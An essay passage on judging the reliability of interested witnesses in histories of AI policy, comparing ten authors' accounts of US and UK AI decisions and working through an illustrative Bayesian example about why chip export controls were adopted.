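Before President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were. When they later asked the students to recall their estimates, many overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. The students had no careers or policies to defend, so people can make this error without being vain.

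Former officials have the same weakness and more reason to give in to it. Writing about fears of an AI arms race in 2020, Buchanan said that "the rhetoric often outpaces the technological reality". Five years later he told ChinaTalk that many of the hypotheses he had brought to the White House "have come true". He published the main hypothesis in 2020, so he isn't inventing his foresight, but he seems surer of that hypothesis now than he was then.

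His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that people are always calling something the next big thing, and asked whether picking AI had just been luck. If twenty groups of officials each bet on a different technology, one may turn out to be right by chance, and podcasters will invite that group. Jake Sullivan's September 2022 speech on technology put biotechnology and clean energy alongside computing, but few people now ask him why he chose clean energy.

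Political memoirs have long had these problems. The historian David Reynolds, in *In Command of History*, compared Winston Churchill's account of the Second World War with the documents and found that Churchill had made his warnings of the 1930s look more consistent than they were. Churchill had warned about Hitler, so the memoir was exaggerating a true claim, which is harder for readers to notice than a false one.

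### Ten accounts compared

For each of ten people, the table lists their position when they gave their account, the people or material they had access to, where the account begins, and what it leaves out.

| Author | Position | Access | Starting point | Favored cause | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao | Journalist critical of OpenAI | OpenAI staff, but not Altman | OpenAI's founding, 2015 | Company influence and donors' money | What Congress planned before Altman testified |
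| Mallaby | Biographer of Hassabis | Hassabis and Sunak's advisers | DeepMind's fight with Google, 2016 | Laboratory heads' warnings, then more capable models | The workers and artists behind AI |
| Bordelon | Reporter in Washington | Critics, some unnamed, and staff lists | First Horizon fellows, 2022 | Philanthropic money | Proof that a fellow changed a bill |
| Buchanan | Former White House official | Took part | Scaling laws, 2020 | A few officials who understood compute | The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* |
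| Clifford | Sunak's summit representative | Took part | GPT-4, 2023 | Rapid progress in AI | The early request for model weights |
| Dunn | Magazine journalist in London | Former advisers, mostly unnamed | Cummings in Downing Street, 2019 | Private warnings to Downing Street | Why similar countries held no summit |
| Berger | Head of Open Philanthropy | Its own grants | Early grants, mid-2010s | Grantees' work | What would have happened without the grants |
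| Barnett | Writer for AI safety advocates | Public events | ChatGPT, 2022 | Impressive language models | Nonprofits' role in the public statements |
| Andreessen | Investor in AI start-ups | The companies he funds | Public warnings, 2023 | Large companies using a panic | Investors who gain from weak rules |
| Ahmed | Academic critical of AI safety | Forums and people she met at Berkeley | Web forums before ChatGPT | A close-knit expert network | The meetings where officials heard its ideas |

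A reader could probably guess the favored cause in most rows from the person's position alone. For example, the head of a foundation credits its grantees, an investor in start-ups blames their large competitors, and a former official credits officials.

Barnett is the clearest exception, because he told an audience of safety advocates that their movement had mattered less than they thought. Hao and Andreessen are a different kind of exception, since they want nearly opposite policies but both say that large AI companies used the fear of catastrophe to their advantage. The explanation a person favors therefore doesn't reveal their politics. Sullivan, who isn't in the table, served in the same White House as Buchanan and supported the same chip controls, but gives AI a smaller part in the decision than Buchanan does.

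The link between writers' positions and the causes they name is also easier to see when we already know who named which cause. Buchanan is a former official, a scholar and an adviser to an AI company, so anyone looking for a link can pick whichever role fits best. A fairer test would be to ask people unfamiliar with the accounts to match a list of positions to a list of causes. Even if they matched most of them correctly, that wouldn't show that the jobs produced the opinions, because people also choose jobs that suit what they already believe.

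### How to weigh an interested witness

Suppose we want to know whether American officials restricted chip exports in 2022 out of concern about advanced AI, including fear that China would get it first. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

We start at even odds, or 50 percent. Then a former official says that he and his colleagues saw advanced AI coming. If they did act for that reason, there's a 90 percent chance he would say so. If they acted for other reasons, he might still say so 60 percent of the time, because foresight is flattering. To update the odds, we multiply them by the ratio of these two chances:

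- Later claim: 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent.
- 2020 article: 50 ÷ 10 = 5, so on its own it would raise even odds to 5 to 1, or 83 percent.
- Both together: 1.5 × 5 = 7.5, so the odds become 7.5 to 1, or 88 percent.

In the second line, the assumed chance of finding an article from 2020 that makes the same case is 50 percent if the concern was real and 10 percent if it wasn't. Either way, such an article is less likely than the later claim. But it is stronger evidence that the concern was real, because nobody in 2020 could have written it to take credit for a decision made in 2022.

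The 88 percent figure depends on the two pieces of evidence being independent, which they are not in Buchanan's case. He published the argument in 2020, so he would almost certainly remind people of it later, whatever his colleagues' reasons were. If he would do so 95 percent of the time when the concern was real and 90 percent of the time when it wasn't, his later claim raises the probability that it was real only from 83 percent to 84. Agreement among McGuire, Chhabra and Buchanan is also weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses, because they worked together and have had years to compare memories.

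The same article can also support one version of the claim and count against another. Buchanan's article doesn't mention AI escaping human control. Suppose an official who feared this would still have left it out 60 percent of the time, perhaps to avoid sounding strange, and one who didn't would have left it out 95 percent of the time. If we again start from even odds, the omission lowers the probability that this fear was behind the controls to about 39 percent.

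Statements against a speaker's interest usually deserve more weight. People are about as likely to make a flattering claim when it is false as when it is true, so the claim is little evidence either way. They seldom make embarrassing claims that are false. If an official would admit to having missed something 20 percent of the time when he had missed it, and only 2 percent of the time when he hadn't, his admission would raise a 50 percent chance that he missed it to 91 percent. We can therefore believe Buchanan, who told ChinaTalk that he would love to say he had known in 2014 and 2015 where AI was heading, but that he had simply found it intriguing.

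Hao made a more important admission. When she started reporting, she thought talk of AI causing utopia or extinction was just rhetoric that helped companies sell products and gain power. She then met people whose voices shook with fear as they described AI killing everyone, and concluded that many of them meant it. Her argument would have been simpler if they had all been pretending. She still thinks their fear helps the companies, but that is a separate claim, and her admission gives us no extra reason to accept it.

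Some apparent admissions do the speaker very little harm. Buchanan conceded that the chip controls didn't depend on AGI, but this also helps defend the policy against anyone who thinks AGI is fantasy. Before giving an admission extra weight, we should ask what the speaker stood to lose by making it.

### What a motive can't show

In March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, David Sacks shared a clip of Marc Andreessen saying that the Biden administration had planned not to let AI start-ups exist. Sacks added that the officials responsible had gone to work for Anthropic, according to *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026), published by the conservative media watchdog MRC Free Speech America. The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump's War Department* also quoted him saying that Biden's staff had gone to Anthropic.

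The hiring is real, and it's a good reason to be careful with what Chhabra or Buchanan says about Anthropic. But it doesn't show that they were wrong about chips or that Andreessen was right about start-ups. Andreessen and Sacks also have an interest, as investors who benefit from weaker AI regulation. If an interest were enough to refute someone, we would have to dismiss both sides and would know nothing about what the administration had planned.

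In the invented example, a motive can at most bring the ratio down to one. If an official is so eager for credit that he would claim foresight whether or not he had it, his claim tells us nothing, and the probability stays at 50 percent rather than falling below it. His eagerness also doesn't change the value as evidence of an article he published two years before the decision.
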